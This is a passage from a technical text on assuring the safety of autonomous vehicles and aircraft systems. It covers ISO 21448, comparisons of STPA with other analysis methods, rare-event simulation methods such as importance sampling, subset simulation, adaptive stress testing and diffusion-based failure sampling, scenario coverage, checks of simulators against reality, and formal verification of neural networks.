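ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it does not cover a shuttle that works as designed and still hits someone. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), and its central concept is functional insufficiency.

A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in performance. The planner's original rule for releasing the brakes is an insufficiency of specification, because the programmers implemented it correctly but the rule was unsafe. The detector's trouble with low sun is a performance insufficiency, because the camera and network cannot always do what the specification requires. An insufficiency may go unnoticed for years until a triggering condition occurs, such as the sun shining directly into the lens as someone steps off the kerb. The standard also covers misuse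 that developers can reasonably foresee, such as a passenger standing up despite a sign to stay seated.

ISO 21448 divides the scenarios a vehicle may meet according to whether the developers know of them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous. For the shuttle, the four groups might include these examples:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses in daylight and the shuttle stops in time | A pedestrian crosses in front of a low sun and the detector misses them |
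| **Unknown** | A marching band fills the street, which nobody considered, and the shuttle waits | A truck backs towards the stationary shuttle, which nobody considered, and the shuttle stays where it is |

The entries in the bottom row are necessarily examples after the fact, since a developer who can name a scenario already knows about it.

Developers deal with known unsafe scenarios by changing the design or the conditions of use. For low sun, they could add a lidar, make the shuttle slow down when glare reaches a certain level, or exclude the worst hours from the operational design domain. They then test the scenario again, and it becomes a known safe one if the shuttle handles it. If some danger remains, they have to show that the residual risk is acceptable.

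Developers look for unknown unsafe scenarios with structured analysis, varied simulations and long test drives, and keep looking after release. An annex to ISO 21448 presents STPA as one possible method of analysis. Once a scenario is found, it joins the known group and engineers can work on it.

Test driving by itself finds unsafe interactions slowly. Suppose there are 100 different unsafe scenarios that nobody has thought of, and each occurs on average once in 10,000 hours of driving. Together they occur about once every 100 hours. In 1,000 hours of test driving, the chance of meeting any particular one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 per cent, so the testers can expect to discover about ten of them. Even if the developer fixes all ten, the shuttle will meet an unsafe scenario about once every 110 hours. If a few days of STPA revealed another 30 real problems and the developer fixed them,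 that would remove more unsafe scenarios than the test driving did.

Developers can never empty the unknown group or count what is in it. They therefore set a validation target in advance, such as a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour over a stated amount of representative driving, and treat reaching it as evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The target gives them a criterion for stopping, which STPA lacks, but the strength of the evidence depends on which driving they choose, since a thousand hours in June reveal little about how the system handles low winter sun.

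Whether a scenario is known also depends on how finely the developers describe it. They may have considered a pedestrian in low sun, but not the same scene on a wet street that reflects the glare from below. Scenarios can change groups too, because retraining the detector makes some known safe scenarios unknown again until someone retests them.

### How much STPA finds

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with traditional techniques, including fault trees and a version of FMEA, STPA found all the same causes and many more, at much lower cost. This strong claim needs support from others, because Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method.

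In the most detailed test, specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), its European and Brazilian counterparts, NASA and the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, learned STPA and applied it to aircraft systems that authorities had already approved after standard assessments. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) describes one of these systems, which automatically shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust. The same command would be dangerous in flight. The specialists found that three systems could interact, with no failure in any of them, to shut down both engines if pilots moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

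The organisers compared the results with real events only afterwards. In 2016 and again in 2018, functions of this type had shut down both engines of an aircraft. Nobody was hurt, but in the second case the aircraft was stuck on the runway after landing, and maintenance staff found no failed component. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the causes matched the flaws that the specialists had identified without knowing of either event.

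That is good evidence that STPA can find serious flaws that the standard process missed, but weaker evidence that STPA is the better method. The specialists examined the systems after the original teams had finished, and a second careful review with any method might have found something new. No group spent the same time on a fresh FMEA, and the published results do not show how many of the specialists' other scenarios were false alarms. One of the evaluation's two authors also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

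The organisers also surveyed participants on whether STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice. Of the participants, 69 per cent said yes, 6 per cent said no and 25 per cent did not answer. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 16 people, all of whom already knew what had gone wrong with the aircraft.

Thomas and Van Houdt also summarise earlier comparisons. In 2014 Rolls-Royce applied STPA to an engine controller that had already been through standard assessments and two years of flight tests, and found a catastrophic common-cause failure and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. Researchers at Beihang University in China compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees in light of 20 serious events, and concluded that only STPA had revealed the gaps behind those events. Knowing about the events may have influenced what the analysts looked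 for. The aircraft maker Embraer avoided part of this problem in 2016 by running STPA on a smoke control system in parallel with its standard methods. It reported that STPA found additional interactions and hidden assumptions about people's behaviour.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, Sulaman, Beer, Felderer and colleagues (2019) applied both methods to a system that helps cars avoid collisions with vehicles ahead, and concluded that the results were similar. This was a single case study, but it contradicts the claim that STPA always finds more than FMEA. STPA's advantage may well depend on the system and on how broadly the FMEA team interprets "failure".

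Google's pilot study is the best-known estimate of how much STPA finds for a given effort. Mylius reports that two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects in the company's software services. If they had done the analysis at the start, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. For a company of Google's size, one major outage could easily cost more than a few months of two engineers' time.

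However, the figure of four assumes that engineers would have recognised the importance of each defect and fixed it in time, which is easier to believe after an incident has occurred. The result also comes from the company, and one of the pilot's two authors, Thomas, co-wrote the handbook. Google's later account mentions hundreds of scenarios from analyses that each took a matter of engineer-weeks, but it does not compare STPA with another method either. The pilot is therefore a reasonable basis for trying STPA on complex software, but it does not show that STPA is better than an FMEA that takes the same effort.

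Aviation bodies have so far introduced STPA alongside their existing methods. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024) includes guidance on it. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) presents AIR6913, a document that describes STPA as a "supplemental lens" for companies that already follow the standard aircraft safety process. The shuttle's developer could combine the methods in the same way, using FMEA and fault trees for the brake lines and STPA for the rules for when to release the brakes.

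## Finding failures in simulation and estimating how often they occur

An STPA can show the town shuttle's developers that the planner might release the brakes when the detector stops detecting a pedestrian, but it doesn't estimate how often this would end in a collision. If it happens once in a million crossings, a few weeks of test driving will probably not reveal it. Developers therefore run the shuttle's software in a simulator and use a search program to look for the crossings with the worst outcomes.

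*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods for finding failures in simulation and estimating how often they occur. These methods treat the system as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so a developer can apply them to a network that is too large to analyse or to a component whose supplier keeps the code secret.

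### Disturbances, failures and three tasks

In a three-second simulated crossing, the shuttle's camera takes 30 images. For each image, the simulator adds two errors to the pedestrian's reported position, one along the road and one across it. A full set of disturbances, x, is therefore a list of 60 numbers. The simulator turns x into a trajectory, s = f(x), which records where the shuttle and the pedestrian are at each moment. The failure condition is a test on that trajectory, in this case whether the shuttle hits the pedestrian.

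The disturbance model, p(x), gives the probability density of each such list, so that errors of a few centimetres are common and errors of 5 metres are rare. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, developers can build it from expert knowledge or learn it from real-world data. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks:

- Falsification means finding any x that makes the system fail.
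- Most-likely-failure analysis means finding the failing x with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation means adding up the probability of every failing x, which gives P_fail.

Falsification might return a crossing in which the detector misplaces the pedestrian by 10 metres in all 30 images, which an engineer would reasonably dismiss. The most likely failure might be one in which the detector places the pedestrian a metre too far to the side for half a second, which is worth fixing. But finding that failure doesn't show how many others there are. The failure probability P_fail includes them all, though any estimate of it depends on how well the distribution p(x) matches the real street.

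A search program makes little progress if its only feedback is whether each run failed. Developers therefore also measure how close each run came to failure, for example by the smallest gap between the shuttle and a pedestrian. The program can then use a run with a gap of 20 centimetres to choose where to search next. Corso and colleagues describe such miss distances as the usual choice for both cars and aircraft. None of these searches can establish that a system has no failures, which would take a mathematical proof.

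### Why random sampling is too slow

The simplest way to estimate P_fail is to draw N sets of disturbances from p(x), run them all and divide the number of failures by N. If the true probability is p, the relative error of this estimate, meaning its standard deviation divided by p, is

√((1 − p) / (pN)).

As *Safe Start* (2026) points out, this grows without limit as p shrinks. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, estimating its probability with a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 100 million runs. That many runs produce about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10 from one study to the next. A developer who did only 10,000 runs would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failure. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. The same arithmetic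 applies to rare failures of language-model agents.

Finding failures through random runs is slow even in simple simulators. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes about 800 million random runs of two cars meeting at an intersection, which took three weeks and produced roughly 5,000 failures. A simulator that renders camera images and models the brakes in detail is far slower.

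### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Write 1_fail(x) for a function that equals 1 if x makes the system fail and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

P_fail = ∫ 1_fail(x) p(x) dx.

Now choose a second distribution, q(x), under which failures are more frequent. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

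P_fail = ∫ 1_fail(x) · (p(x) / q(x)) · q(x) dx.

The second integral is an average over samples from q. A developer can therefore draw N samples from q, give each one the weight w(x) = p(x) / q(x), and estimate

P_fail ≈ (1/N) × (the sum of the weights of the failing samples).

If q makes a failure 500 times more likely, that failure gets a weight of 1/500 in the estimate. The estimate is unbiased, or right on average over many repetitions, if q can produce every x that leads to failure.

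Suppose the sun shines straight into the shuttle's camera in one crossing out of 1,000, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian in one out of 100 of those. If it never does so otherwise, P_fail is 1 in 100,000. The developers run 20,000 simulated crossings and put glare in half of them. Each glare run has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The 10,000 glare runs produce about 100 collisions, so the estimate is

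100 × 0.002 / 20,000 = 0.00001,

which is correct. The relative error is about 10 per cent. Random sampling would have needed 10 million runs to do as well, or 500 times as many.

The method is much less reliable when failures also occur where nobody expected them. Suppose the shuttle also hits the pedestrian in one out of 100,000 crossings without glare, for a reason the developers have not thought of. The true probability is now about 2 in 100,000. The 10,000 runs without glare have only a 10 per cent chance of including such a collision, so about nine studies in ten would contain none and give an estimate of 1 in 100,000, half the true figure. In most of the others, the collision would occur once, and its weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to 11 in 100,000, more than five times the true figure. The errors cancel out when averaged over many studies, but a developer usually carries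 out only one.

Corso and colleagues give the ideal choice of q, which is p(x) restricted to the failures and divided by P_fail. With it, every sample would be a failure and every study would estimate P_fail exactly. Researchers can't use it directly because it depends on P_fail, the number they are trying to find. Practical methods approximate it in rounds. The cross-entropy method, for example, runs a batch of samples, picks out the most dangerous ones, fits a simple distribution to them and draws the next batch from that distribution. For learned systems, researchers have also used earlier, worse versions of a network to find where failures cluster. This may work less well if retraining has moved the failures.

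Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prevent very large weights by drawing a fixed share of the samples from the original p(x). If that share is 1 − α, no weight can exceed 1 / (1 − α). In a simulation of a car braking behind another, their upper limit on the failure probability approached the true value much faster than the standard limit from random sampling. In a simulation of a small drone, a million runs gave a limit of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from random sampling and a true value of about 0.0137. The gain was small because some failures fell outside the region they had marked as dangerous. Both systems failed in roughly 1 per cent of runs, so neither example tests the method on events as rare as those that matter for a shuttle.

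### Subset simulation

Another approach breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. A collision requires the gap between shuttle and pedestrian to fall below 2 metres, then below 1 metre, and so on down to zero. The probability of a collision is the product of the probabilities of each step given the one before. If there are six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, the probability of a collision is one in a million.

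The program starts with a batch of random runs and keeps the tenth with the smallest gaps. It copies these runs, makes small random changes to their disturbances consistent with p(x), and keeps only the changed runs whose gaps are still below the current threshold. It repeats this selection and copying until the threshold reaches zero. If all the runs in a batch were independent, six batches of 5,400 would give a relative error of 10 per cent, using about 32,000 runs instead of 100 million. The actual number needed is higher because copies of the same run resemble each other.

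Statisticians call this method subset simulation or multilevel splitting. It works best when runs approach failure gradually. If the detector misses someone completely, the gap may jump straight from comfortable to zero, and the early batches then don't help show where to search. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents a related method that combines the levels with importance sampling. It gave accurate estimates in numerical examples with probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners at a large carmaker said they already used techniques like subset simulation, but that scenarios with many variables were a serious obstacle.

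### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A developer trains a second program, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. At every time step the adversary chooses a disturbance, such as an error in a pedestrian's reported position. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, who used the method on a driverless truck, defined the reward as follows:

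| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a collision | 0 |
| The run ends without a collision | −α − c × (smallest distance to the other vehicle) |
| Any other time step, with disturbance a | log p(a) |

The last row encourages the adversary to choose plausible disturbances. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the adversary earns the most reward by causing a collision with the most likely sequence of errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an error of three standard deviations lowers the reward by 4.5 points more than no error, and an error of one standard deviation lowers it by 0.5 more. Nine of the smaller errors in a row therefore carry the same penalty as one of the larger, and the adversary will use whichever is more effective at causing a collision.

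The penalty α has to be large enough that the adversary scores better by causing a collision, even when that requires unlikely noise. When Warner and colleagues set α to 10,000, the adversary caused collisions in 96 per cent of training runs. At 500 it did so in 45 per cent, but the noise it used was much more likely under the disturbance model. A larger α therefore gives developers more failures, but less plausible ones.

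The method's best-known use is in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes tests of a prototype of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots how to avoid other aircraft. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator was too complicated for the adversary to control every part of it, so the adversary instead chose the starting numbers for the simulator's random number generators. The researchers found several categories of near collision and reported them to the ACAS X team. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X did worse than the older system it was to replace, and the results contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X.

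Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their adversary steers several other vessels towards a ship with an automatic collision-avoidance system, and it loses reward for abrupt course changes that no real captain would make. It receives only part of the simulator's state, so they gave it a memory of earlier observations. They could then use the same adversary to test another version of the collision-avoidance system, which would suit a developer who updates software often.

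The main weakness is that the adversary tends to repeat itself, which researchers call mode collapse. Once it has found one high-reward way to cause a collision, training gives it little incentive to find another. A developer who fixes that one failure may wrongly believe that no others remain.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) addresses this weakness by sampling from the whole range of failures, each in proportion to its likelihood. It uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into something that resembles its training examples by removing a little noise at a time. Here the training examples are lists of disturbances.

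The program first draws disturbances from p(x), simulates them and records how close each run came to failure. It trains the diffusion model on the disturbances and these records, so that the model can generate disturbances for a requested level of danger. It then uses the model to generate disturbances for levels between the current one and failure, and simulates them to measure how dangerous they are. Next it tightens the level so that, for example, only the worst 30 or 50 per cent of the new runs qualify, and retrains the model on all the runs so far that meet the previous level. The program repeats these steps until the level reaches failure.

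Delecki and colleagues compared the diffusion model with adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method on five simulated problems. In one, a spacecraft had to land on a pad despite errors in its measured position and tilt. They first collected 1,000 failures by random sampling, which took 2 billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. Each method then had 100,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing ended up causing a failure in 91 per cent of its runs and the diffusion model in 67 per cent. But 88 per cent of the randomly sampled failures had a close match among the diffusion model's failures, and only 3 per cent had one among those from adaptive stress testing. In a test of an F-16 fighter's ground-avoidance system, with 1,200 disturbances per run, the shares matched were 98 per cent for the diffusion model and 0.2 per cent for adaptive stress testing.

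These comparisons were possible only because the researchers could run billions of simulations to find out what the true failures looked like. Developers of a system that needs the method have no such reference, so they cannot measure how much the model has missed. The diffusion model also does not estimate P_fail by itself. A perfect sample of failures shows what proportion of them involve low sun, for example, but not whether failures occur once in a thousand crossings or once in a billion.

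*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern for cars at an intersection. Up to 21 per cent of the diffusion model's samples led to collisions. When cars approached from the north, the cross-entropy method produced collisions at least as often, but it generated too many of a rare kind and too few of the common ones.

### The truck experiment

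Until recently, researchers had tried these methods almost only on simple driving programs. Warner and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling to a commercial planner for driverless trucks. Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks, supported the work, and three of the nine authors are from the company.

In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a motorway while noise distorts the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. A standard program from academic research, the Intelligent Driver Model, crashed in 40 per cent of random runs. The commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000. Warner and colleagues trained each search method on 1,000 runs and then evaluated it on another 300:

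| | Random sampling | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in the evaluation | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the noise | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared speed difference at impact | – | 165 | 115 |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.023 | $0.518 |

The 2,000 random runs took 26 hours, or about 47 seconds each. At that rate, the 100 million runs needed to measure a one-in-a-million failure would take 150 years on the same equipment. Each search method cost at most about $20 in computing for training and evaluation combined, excluding the trial runs used to choose settings. Price is therefore a weak reason to choose between them, even though each collision found by the diffusion model cost more than 20 times as much as one found by the other method.

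The difference in likelihood is more important. The scale is logarithmic, so a gap of almost 1,400 means that the diffusion model's noise was far more probable under the disturbance model than the adversary's, by a factor with hundreds of digits if the runs lasted equally long. The diffusion model's noise was about as likely as the noise in the random runs. The adversary almost always caused collisions, but its sequences of errors were practically impossible under the disturbance model.

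The diffusion model's failures were also more varied. Warner and colleagues studied the adversary's failures with principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns that many sequences share. The sideways errors nearly all followed one pattern, while the errors along the road fell into three groups. When the researchers fed each group's typical noise back into the simulator, it reproduced the collisions in every scenario they tried. Such a pattern is more useful to engineers than hundreds of separate crashes, because they can look for a fault in the perception system that would produce it. The patterns also exposed a flaw in the search. The adversary had first added errors to the right, although only errors to the left helped to cause the collision.

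The diffusion model did much worse here than on the F-16, where about 69 per cent of its samples produced failures. The truck's planner may be harder to make fail, but the model also had a hundredth as many training runs. Limits on simulation time prevented longer training, so the method can probably do better than 3 per cent.

### Collisions that no planner could avoid

A planner can be in a simulated collision without having made a mistake. Warner and colleagues examined the nine collisions among the diffusion model's 300 runs. In four, avoiding the crash would at some point have required braking at more than 7 m/s², which is more than the truck's brakes can deliver. They classified these four as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures. Ten other runs were near misses, in which the truck came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

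The five planner failures are the most useful result because the truck could have stopped and did not. Earlier braking might also have prevented some of the four collisions labeled "unavoidable". A truck that starts braking late will also end up needing to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², and the required deceleration passed that limit on average only 0.23 seconds before impact.

Developers can avoid the ambiguity by choosing scenarios that are difficult but possible for the vehicle to handle. The practitioners at the carmaker thought highly of one such method, CCTest, which uses the limits of braking and acceleration to calculate the hardest situation that a vehicle can still handle. The town shuttle needs 6.6 metres to stop from 20 km/h, so in a test where a pedestrian steps out 7 metres ahead, a collision would reveal a fault.

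### Why the percentages are not accident rates

Both methods in the table search for failures on purpose, so their rates of about 3 and 95 per cent measure how well the search works, not how often the truck crashes in cut-ins. The 2,000 random runs produced no collisions. If the true rate under the disturbance model were above 0.15 per cent, the chance of at least one collision in those runs would have been more than 95 per cent. The diffusion model's 3.1 per cent is about 20 times that limit. Turning it into an estimate of P_fail would require weights, as in importance sampling, and Warner and colleagues did not calculate such an estimate.

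Even a correct P_fail would not be the failure rate on real roads, because the noise in the experiment was not based on measurements of a real sensor. Warner and colleagues used a normal distribution whose spread increases with distance. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation is 2 metres along the road and little more than 0.2 metres across it. They treat this as an upper bound, the largest error that a specification would allow. A sensor that meets the specification makes smaller errors, so they expect the truck to be at least as safe with it as in the simulation. Developers can therefore avoid an expensive study of each sensor, and the results remain useful when the hardware changes.

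The bound limits how large the errors are, but not how long they last. The model draws the error at each time step independently, so the chance that the sideways error exceeds one standard deviation to the left ten times in a row is 0.16¹⁰, or about one in 100 million. A camera knocked slightly out of line would make that kind of error all day, with each error well within the specification. The claim that a real sensor must be at least as safe as the model therefore holds only if its errors are as independent as the model's. The experiment also covered only one type of manoeuvre, and Warner and colleagues state that they did not explore the difference between simulation and reality.

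### Choosing scenarios and measuring coverage

All these methods search within a scenario that someone has chosen. In scenario-based testing, developers describe types of situation and vary the details. The German research project PEGASUS developed a widely cited version because, as *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, proving safety by distance driven is impractical. A scenario such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van" has parameters, including the walking speed, the distance and the light. With ten parameters and ten values for each, this one scenario yields 10 billion tests.

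Developers cannot run every possible test, so they need to measure how well their tests cover the possibilities. Corso and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Dispersion measures the largest untested gap. If the shuttle's developers have tested walking speeds of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 metres per second, the largest gap lies between the last two, and the next test should be at about 2.25. Discrepancy measures how unevenly the tests are spread, so a quarter of the range that contains only 5 per cent of the tests would increase it. Developers can also track how much coverage each new test adds and stop when it adds almost none.

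These measures depend on the list of parameters. If nobody included the colour of the pedestrian's coat, the tests can reach full coverage without including a dark coat against a dark wall. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls for tests to cover at least all the essential scenarios in the original design. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes work by de Gelder and colleagues, who measure both how much of the operational design domain the recorded scenarios cover and how much of the recorded driving fits the developers' scenario categories. The second measure partly compensates for gaps in the list, because if 4 per cent of the driving in the town matches no category, the developers know they have left something out.

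High coverage does not yield a failure probability either, because difficult scenarios usually make up a much larger share of a test suite than of ordinary driving. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving programs, for adding up failures from critical and ordinary tests without accounting for how often such situations occur on real roads. A shuttle that fails in 2 per cent of a suite could be very safe or very dangerous, depending on whether it fails in rare situations, such as meeting a marching band, or common ones, such as meeting people with umbrellas.

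### Checking the simulator

Simulation can mislead developers in two ways. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use "false confidence" for cases where a real failure does not appear in simulation, and "false alarms" for simulated failures that would not occur in reality. False confidence is the more serious problem because it can put a dangerous vehicle on the road, whereas false alarms waste engineers' time.

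Developers check a simulator by reproducing the same situation in the real world and in simulation, then comparing the results. For the town shuttle, they could stage a crossing with a pedestrian dummy on a test track, measure it, and rebuild it in the simulator. They would compare the camera images, the detector's list of objects, the braking and the outcome. Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the next. A simulated street may look realistic to people, yet the detector may react differently to its textures than to real ones. Crude images may still be adequate if the detector finds everyone in them.

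Whether a simulator error matters depends on the test. If the simulated brakes deliver 4 m/s² and the real ones 3.6, the simulated shuttle stops from 20 km/h in 6.6 metres and the real one in about 7.1. Both stop in time for a pedestrian 10 metres away, but if the pedestrian is 6.8 metres away, the simulated shuttle stops safely and the real one hits them. Search methods are especially sensitive to such errors because they favour cases where the outcome is close. They may also find failures caused only by a fault in the simulator.

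*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on artificial rain for testing sensors, reduces the problem to whether developers can measure the gap between simulated and real conditions and whether that gap changes the test's conclusion. Research has concentrated on measuring the gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that 94 per cent reported some kind of validation or measurement. But only 61 studies used measures from more than one of the main groups (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and even those did not necessarily establish which differences lead to wrong test results. A regulator given evidence that simulated images closely resemble real ones should therefore still ask whether simulated and real tests produce the same result.

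Developers often save time by searching for failures in a fast, simple simulator and confirming them in a slow, detailed one. In the experiments for *SimFusion* (2026), researchers rechecked every failure from the simple simulators in detailed ones, since the simple ones could be unreliable. They also repeated runs with inconsistent results, because some simulators give different outcomes for the same inputs. Rechecking failures removes false alarms, but to find failures that the simple simulator missed, developers also need to repeat a sample of the passing runs in the detailed one.

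### What limits these methods in practice

The 21 practitioners from the carmaker who took part in the review considered most of the research relevant but had trouble using it. Many of their scenarios were recordings of real drives, which their software could replay but not freely alter, so a search program would have had nothing to adjust. They also found some methods too complicated to fit into their existing tools. Song and colleagues report that the practitioners wanted a common framework for comparing methods, since each new method tends to come with its own tests.

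The practitioners repeatedly raised concerns about realism. They doubted the value of methods that change individual pixels in a camera image, because a real camera may never record such an image. They had seen the colour of people's clothes cause a detector to miss them, so they were more interested in a study that put specially designed patterns on a pedestrian's T-shirt. A disturbance model would need to include clothing to find such failures, so one that only shifts reported positions would miss them.

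The researchers looked for studies on the two questions that the practitioners rated most important: how to test systems in which one network does most of the processing from camera image to driving command, and how to argue that the testing is complete. Of the 17 studies they selected, 16 were about generating dangerous scenarios and only one was about completeness. The practitioners still did not know what level of coverage to aim for, how much they could achieve, or how to relate it to safety.

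Song, Gao and colleagues found much the same uncertainty when they interviewed one expert from each of nine companies in six countries (*In the Driver's Seat*, 2026). Most of these companies start with software in a simulator, then connect real hardware to it, and finally use a complete vehicle. One interviewee explained that software simulation alone cannot expose hardware failures or delays, so a planner that passes every simulated crossing may still brake too late once it runs on the shuttle's own computer. The companies had various criteria for moving from one stage to the next, but no settled way to decide when the evidence as a whole was sufficient. Nine people cannot represent an industry, and the researchers found seven of them through their own contacts. Still, their answers agree with those from the carmaker: developers now have effective tools for finding failures but much weaker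 ones for deciding when they have searched thoroughly enough.

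## Proving properties of neural networks and control loops

A search program can run a million simulated crossings without finding a collision, but a crossing it did not run could still end in one. A mathematical proof can rule out collisions for every case in a stated set, however large. The engineer must supply a model that a computer can analyze, the set of inputs or starting states to cover, and the property to prove, written as a formula.

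A trained network is already such a model, because it is a fixed formula, though a very long one. Most networks that engineers try to verify consist of weighted sums and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each ReLU therefore has two cases, and a network with thousands of them has far too many combinations of cases to check one by one.

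### Bounding and splitting

Take a network with one input and two ReLUs,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),

and suppose an engineer wants to prove that y ≥ 0 for every x between 0 and 1. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible value at each step. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The lowest possible difference is therefore 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1. The statement that y lies between −0.5 and 1 is true, but it does not prove the property.

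The bounds are loose because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as if they could vary separately. To reach −0.5, x would have to be 0 in one of them and 1 in the other. Splitting the input at 0.5 removes enough of the slack:

- For x between 0 and 0.5, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 0.5 and ReLU(x − 0.5) is exactly 0, so y lies between 0 and 0.5.
- For x between 0.5 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0.5 and 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 and 1.

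In both halves y is at least 0, which completes the proof. The upper bound of 1 is still too high, since y never exceeds 0.5, but the property does not depend on it.

This procedure, called branch and bound, bounds the output over the whole set. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the set and tries again on each piece. It also tests individual points, because one real violation ends the search with a counterexample. Splitting the inputs works when there are only a few, but for an image with 3,000 pixel values, halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁰⁰ pieces. For images, programs usually split on the ReLUs instead, treating negative and positive inputs to each ReLU as separate cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these cases. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, note that verifying even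 simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. Instead of two numbers, a program can carry straight lines through the network. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is simply x, and ReLU(x − 0.5) never rises above the line 0.5x, which joins its two end points. Therefore

y ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x ≥ 0,

and the proof needs no split at all. The program also has some choice of lines. A ReLU never falls below αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the upper bound on y is 1, and with α = 1 it is 0.5, the true maximum. Passing such lines from layer to layer is called bound propagation. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes automatically, runs the calculation on graphics processors, and splits only where the lines are still too loose.

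### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers built an experimental form of it from 45 small neural networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter and scores five possible turn advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with a solver called Reluplex, which extends a standard algorithm for linear equations with steps that repair any ReLU whose input and output do not match. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

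Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verification tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47. α,β-CROWN typically needed about two seconds for a proof.

Across the competition's main track, which had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. Second place, with 3,108 solved, went to Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers created in two months with an AI coding agent. The winner's results on five groups of problems show how much the difficulty varies:

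| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, slightly moved camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 209 s | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
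| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

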